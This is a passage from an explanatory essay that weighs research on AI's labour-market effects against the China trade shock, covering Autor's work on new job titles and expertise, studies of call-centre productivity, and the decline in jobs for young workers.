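Rotman is right that national averages can hide serious harm. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, draws a more hopeful lesson from the China shock. He argues that national unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and that AI will likewise create more jobs than it destroys (Rogelberg 2026, *The gains will be substantial*). But unemployment could stay low despite great local damage, partly because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the 2013 estimates, they accounted for almost three-quarters of the fall in employment.

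Rotman's own evidence has the same weakness. Comparing unemployment rates across occupations misses people who give up on working. It also misses graduates who never find a first job, since the statistics classify unemployed people by their last occupation.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, uses a wider range of evidence and still finds little overall effect. Between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Employment in highly exposed occupations was also fairly stable. McEntarfer is one of the three authors, so the brief is not fully independent of what she told Rotman. She and her co-authors caution that AI could be causing pockets of disruption that national figures do not show.

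Rotman's point about late measurement also holds for trade. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2012) was still a working paper in May 2012, more than ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization, by which time the surge in imports had already levelled off. Economists have started much earlier with AI. David Deming of Harvard told Rotman that he and his colleagues had surveyed several thousand people about their use of generative AI every three months since 2024.

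But AI is harder to measure than imports. Customs officials record imported goods, whereas nobody keeps a national record of the tasks that companies hand over to AI. Brynjolfsson complained to Rotman that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, but "we're not investing even 1% of that on understanding the transition".

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, tested the analogy in *AI versus the China Shock*. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, while the ten most exposed to AI had only 1.2 times the average. With AI, a town is therefore less likely to lose its main source of income all at once. The even spread also makes Autor's method harder to repeat, because it depends on large differences between places.

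Workers exposed to AI are also better educated and better paid. EIG points out that the lowest-paid third of manufacturing workers in industries hit by Chinese imports lost the equivalent of about 1.2 years of earnings over 16 years, while the highest-paid third lost almost nothing. EIG takes this as a reason to worry less about AI.

That conclusion may be too optimistic. Well-paid manufacturing workers hit by the China shock could move to companies and industries that did not compete with China, but an accountant whose tasks AI has taken over may find employers in every industry and city using the same software. EIG's figures also rely on task ratings by people and an early version of GPT-4, and AI has become far more capable since then.

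Rotman also claims that AI threatens more workers than Chinese imports did. By EIG's measure, about 27 per cent of American workers are in occupations where AI could at least halve the time needed for half or more of the tasks. Only about 5 per cent worked in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports. These figures support his claim, but exposed workers will not necessarily lose their jobs. EIG considers mass displacement unlikely, partly because companies need time to build enough data centres. It adds that the Federal Reserve could respond more effectively to a national slump than to the collapse of a few towns.

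Autor rejects the close comparison. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock". Autor expects AI to affect particular functions within jobs across many industries and regions. In his view, Chinese competition forced American manufacturers to cut their prices without benefiting them, whereas AI can make a company more productive. If lower costs bring in enough new customers, the company may keep its staff or hire more.

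SIEPR cites a study in which companies that adopted AI increased employment by 10 per cent over the next two years. This is weak evidence that AI created the jobs, because growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI. Autor still expects AI to displace workers, though he said the displacement would have "a very different texture".

The differences affect which policies would help. Hanson suggested more generous unemployment insurance and training tailored to the regions that a trade shock hits, but regional aid is poorly suited to job losses spread across the country. Rotman's proposal to retrain workers would help people wherever they live. It also addresses a problem that Autor and colleagues reported in 2025, that former factory workers' earnings had not recovered even though employment had in the places exposed to the trade shock.

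## New kinds of work and the case that AI could restore middle-class jobs

Retraining helps only if there are decent jobs to train for. Rotman had raised this problem in January 2024, in *People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs*, where he described the number of jobs AI might create as a "critical wild card". He said this number was notoriously hard to estimate, but cited a calculation by Autor and colleagues that 60 per cent of employment in 2018 was in types of jobs that did not exist before 1940. A month later, Autor published an essay arguing that AI could also improve the work open to people without university degrees.

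### From ChatGPT back to 1938

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rotman's MIT Technology Review article *ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy* described a gold rush among companies that saw a chance to make money from it. Rotman wrote that the effect on workers was "far less obvious". Productivity had grown slowly since about 2005, and he asked whether ChatGPT would speed it up and whether it would widen or reduce inequality. According to FAUN.dev's summary of the article, generative AI could make less skilled workers more capable, or it could replace people and push wages down.

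The January 2024 article went back to December 1938, when American unemployment was around 20 per cent and MIT's president, Karl Compton, wrote in the same magazine that for industry as a whole "technological unemployment is a myth". He argued that new technologies created new industries and that cheaper goods found more buyers. He also accepted that machines could seriously harm a town whose mill had closed. Autor's 60 per cent figure supports Compton's optimism about the whole economy, but it doesn't show how such towns fared.

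In *How to fine-tune AI for prosperity* (August 2024), Rotman drew on Daron Acemoglu's work to make the case for AI that creates jobs. He did not mention Autor.

### How to count new kinds of work

The 60 per cent figure comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). Americans describe their jobs in their own words in the census. The Census Bureau sorts the answers using an index of job titles, and adds titles as they become more common. Autor and colleagues compared editions of this index over eight decades and counted a title as new work when it first appeared. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Other new titles, such as "conference planner" in 1990, have little to do with technology.

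Public census files show how many people work in each occupation, but not how many hold each title within it. The researchers therefore had to estimate:

Workers in new titles ≈ workers in the occupation × (new titles ÷ all titles)

*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, a follow-up study by Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), explains the method with an occupation that has 200 titles, ten of them new. The formula assigns 5 per cent of its workers to new work, which is 5,000 people if the occupation employs 100,000. The ten new titles might really have 500 workers or 20,000. By this method, just over 60 per cent of people employed in 2018 were in specialties introduced since 1940. Rotman's summary is fair, but it makes an estimate sound like a headcount. Many of the new titles are also specialties within old occupations.

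For the follow-up, Autor and colleagues matched each job description that people wrote on confidential census surveys between 2011 and 2023 to the closest title in the index. In its April 2026 summary, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reports that 18 per cent of workers were in jobs introduced since 1970. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 60 per cent over 78 years, even allowing for the different periods. If new work had replaced old work at a steady pace, the earlier figure would imply about 43 per cent over the 48 years from 1970 to 2018. Either new work appeared much faster before 1970, or the two methods count it very differently. The follow-up's direct count is probably the better guide to recent decades.

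### Which inventions create work, and for whom

To find out where new titles come from, Autor and colleagues used the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018. Software converted each patent and each occupation's description into numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers used these to measure how similar each patent was to each occupation. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers in an occupation do. They classed it as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces, because such an invention can make the work more useful or more varied. For electricians, a machine that strips and joins cables would be automation because it resembles their tasks. A solar panel would be augmentation because it resembles something they install, and it might create a new specialty. A patent could count as both or as neither.

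New titles tended to appear in occupations with more augmentation patents, but automation patents did not predict them. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The race between automation and new work*, the two kinds of patent often appear in the same occupation, which makes their effects hard to separate and the contrast more impressive. Augmentation was associated with rising demand for an occupation's workers, and automation with falling demand. Competition from Chinese imports also slowed the appearance of new titles, so the China shock may have prevented some new kinds of work in exposed industries as well as eliminating existing jobs.

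From 1940 to 1980, many new job titles were in middle-paid factory and office work, including specialties for bookkeepers, foremen and mechanics. After 1980, new work shifted towards well-paid professions such as software development and, to a lesser extent, towards low-paid personal services such as hairdressing. New work therefore contributed to polarization. It had once given people without degrees a way into the middle class, but it increasingly went to graduates.

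In the 2026 study, workers under 30 are the most likely to be in new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. People with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in it than high-school graduates. New work also pays more than existing work for similar people in the same occupation and industry. Autor and his colleagues attribute the difference to scarcity, since few people can do a job that has just appeared. The extra pay is smaller for older job titles, as one would expect if more people learn the work over time. The extra pay is about four times as large for titles linked to new technology as for other new titles.

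Governments can encourage new work too. During the Second World War, the United States built large factories in some counties but not in similar ones. The share of workers in new kinds of jobs was the same in both groups in 1940, but by 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories. The effect is small, but it is some of the best evidence that new work responds to demand.

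### Why three-fifths is not a promise

The 60 per cent figure is the share of 2018 employment in new specialties. It does not show whether there were enough jobs, because the share would be the same if half the jobs in both new and old specialties disappeared. Other evidence shows that American employment grew over the period.

The new work also took 78 years to build up, and AI could displace people much faster. The balance between automation and augmentation was already getting worse before generative AI. In the published abstract of *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues report that automation reduced demand for labour more strongly after 1980 than before, while the benefits of augmentation did not grow. Autor wrote in 2024 that "no economic law" makes new work offset automation.

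Even if as many jobs are created as lost, the new ones may go to other people. In his January 2024 article, Rotman describes the telephone operators who lost their work to mechanical switching. In cities that adopted it between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade. Most of those who lost their jobs would have gained little from a new specialty in electronics that appeared twenty years later.

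Another difficulty is that earlier machines could not do most of the new work they led to. Aircraft created jobs for air traffic controllers but could not direct traffic. An AI system that can learn from examples may be able to learn a new specialty almost as soon as the specialty appears. The historical record cannot show how often that will happen.

### Autor's case for the middle class

In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) still expected rich countries to have more jobs than workers. He argued that the greater danger was people's expertise losing its value.

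Autor defines expertise as the knowledge or skill that a task requires. It earns higher pay only if the task is valuable and few people can do it. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. A controller could do the crossing guard's job immediately, but the guard would need years of training to direct air traffic.

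Autor then divides the history of work by the expertise employers needed. Before the Industrial Revolution, artisans such as blacksmiths spent years learning the steps of a craft and the judgement to adapt them. Factories broke the craft into simple steps and destroyed much of its value. As machinery became more complex, employers needed workers such as machinists, typists and bookkeepers, who could read, calculate and follow exacting procedures. This "mass expertise", as Autor calls it, suited the growing number of Americans with high-school diplomas and helped to build a middle class.

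Computers later took over much of this rule-following work but helped doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose "elite expertise" combines rules with judgement about individual cases.

Autor argues that AI could reverse this because it can support judgement as well as supply information. With suitable training, a nurse or paralegal could use AI's advice to take on some decisions that only doctors or lawyers make now. More people would do well-paid work, and medical and legal services would become cheaper. He describes his thesis as "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

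Autor's main example of sharing out expert work is the nurse practitioner, and it does not involve AI. Nurse practitioners are American registered nurses with an extra master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only doctors could do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Electronic medical records helped them make better decisions, but Autor gives most of the credit to the nurses and doctors who created training programmes and won changes to the law despite opposition from the American Medical Association.

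The example of nurse practitioners shows that more people can do expert work without it becoming badly paid. It is weaker as a model for the middle class, since nurse practitioners have two degrees and earn far more than the typical worker. It also suggests that better software would not have been enough, because the law had prevented nurses from doing the work however capable they were.

### What the experiments measured

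Autor offered several early studies as proof of concept. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40 per cent faster, and the weakest writers using it did about as well as the median writer without it. Programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a set task about 56 per cent faster than those without it.

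The call-centre study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond is more useful because it followed people in their actual jobs. An AI tool suggested replies to customer service agents, who could use or ignore them. Rotman reported that the agents' productivity rose by 14 per cent on average and by 35 per cent among inexperienced workers. In the version published in 2025, which covered 5,172 agents, the average gain was 15 per cent. The most experienced agents worked slightly faster but at slightly lower quality.

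New agents with the tool reached the level of experienced colleagues in three months instead of ten. They also seem to have learned from it. During outages, agents who had used the tool still did better than those who had never had it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*.

These results support Autor's claim that AI can narrow differences in performance, but they do not show that it can restore middle-class jobs. The agents got better at customer service but did not move into a better-paid occupation. An employer that can train a replacement in three months also has less reason to pay for experience. A direct test would examine whether paralegals who use AI take over work from lawyers and earn more as a result.

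Even capable AI does not always help experts. In an experiment with radiologists, AI predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the doctors, but access to them did not improve the doctors' diagnoses. The doctors often overruled confident predictions and deferred to uncertain ones. Autor concluded that radiologists needed training in how to use the AI. One could also conclude that a hospital might do better to let the AI read some scans alone.

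### Two clerks and two kinds of automation

Autor and Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, later developed a theory of when automation raises pay and when it lowers it, which they published in a 2025 paper called *Expertise*. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they explain the theory by comparing two occupations that both seemed vulnerable to computers.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
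| **What computers took over** | Filing and basic arithmetic | Tracking stock and calculating prices |
| **What remained** | Difficult reconciliations and problem-solving | Mainly counting and stocking shelves |
| **Change in wages** | Up 39% | Down 13% |
| **Change in employment** | Down 32% | Up 175% |

Accounting clerks lost the easiest part of their work. The remaining work was harder, so fewer people could do it and employers had to pay them more. Inventory clerks lost the part that required training. Many more people could then do the job, and competition among them held wages down.

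Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They estimated how much expertise each task required from the words in its description, treating rare, specialized vocabulary as a sign of expert work. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 per cent and its employment tended to fall. Separately, an occupation that loses tasks tends to lose both jobs and pay.

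This creates a problem for the hope Autor expressed in 2024. If AI lets more people do a specialist's job, it will probably reduce the specialist's pay. Suppose the job pays $100,000 and AI opens it to people who now earn $40,000. If the wage falls to $70,000, each newcomer gains $30,000 and each existing specialist loses $30,000, and the job could still be a good middle-class one. If it falls to $45,000, the newcomers gain little and the specialists lose more than half their income. The result depends largely on how much training the job still requires. Nurse practitioners are close to the first case, and inventory clerks illustrate the risk of the second.

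### The missing beginners

In software development, the same tool can have both effects. Autor and Thompson argue that AI takes over senior engineers' inexpert tasks, such as routine debugging, and leaves them more time for design. For junior engineers, it takes over the expert part of the job, which is writing basic code. The theory therefore predicts lower pay for beginners, but possibly more jobs, as people with less technical skill enter the field.

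So far, the evidence on young workers is less encouraging. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that after late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline, and pay changed little. If AI caused the fall, employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than more of them at lower wages.

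Whether AI caused the decline is still in dispute. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Few businesses had made much use of generative AI when the decline began. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same companies and found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes the alternative explanations less convincing. But a company short of money may stop hiring beginners before it dismisses experienced staff, and comparing workers within a company does not rule that out. The small overall effects in the data that Rotman used in May 2026 do not settle the question either, because beginners in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

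The loss of junior jobs would also make it harder for workers to gain the expertise that Autor's argument requires. Companies cannot all hire people who gained their experience somewhere else. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, medical-style residencies or similar schemes to provide that experience if experienced workers are valuable enough. That seems plausible in the long run, but it would do little for people who graduate before such schemes exist.

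### If expertise becomes cheap

The most serious objection to Autor's essay is that AI may make expertise so abundant that nobody will pay much for it. Autor argues that tools usually make a foundation of expertise more valuable, and he uses YouTube as an example. A video on replacing a fuse box is useful to someone with electrical training, but an amateur who follows it could be electrocuted if the box in the wall differs from the one in the video.

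The comparison holds up best for physical work, and it is less convincing for work on a screen. An untrained person whom AI tells how to insert a catheter still lacks the manual skill to do it. On a screen, AI can answer questions and respond to an unusual case, which a video cannot, and then carry out the task. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. A beginner who supervises such an agent may add little, and a senior engineer may need fewer beginners.

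Autor also wrote in 2024 that AI was untrustworthy with facts and numbers and did not respect rules. He saw it as the reverse of a conventional computer and thought people were still needed to check its work. AI still makes mistakes, but it can now write and run conventional programs, and it has produced mathematical proofs that other software has checked line by line. That leaves fewer tasks for which a person with moderate training is the obvious choice.

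Acemoglu doubts the hopeful outcome for a different reason. In comments published by Chicago Booth, he agreed that generative AI could help workers without degrees, but added, "I do not see the current path achieving this". He thought the evidence suggested that less educated and lower-paid workers would suffer most of the displacement. His view is compatible with Autor's claim that the outcome is attainable, but if he is right, companies are less likely to bring it about unprompted.

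Autor himself has become less confident. In 2024 he called predictions that machines would outperform people at most valuable work "likely wrong". In their later essay, he and Thompson take seriously a future in which human labour loses all its scarcity value. They also warn that partnerships between people and AI may not last. In chess, teams of humans and computers briefly outperformed either alone, until the computers improved and the human partners had nothing to add. Autor and Thompson think the same may be happening in customer service.

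They remain highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. As insurance, they propose giving every person a share in productive assets from birth, so people would have some income from machines if they could no longer earn it from their own expertise.
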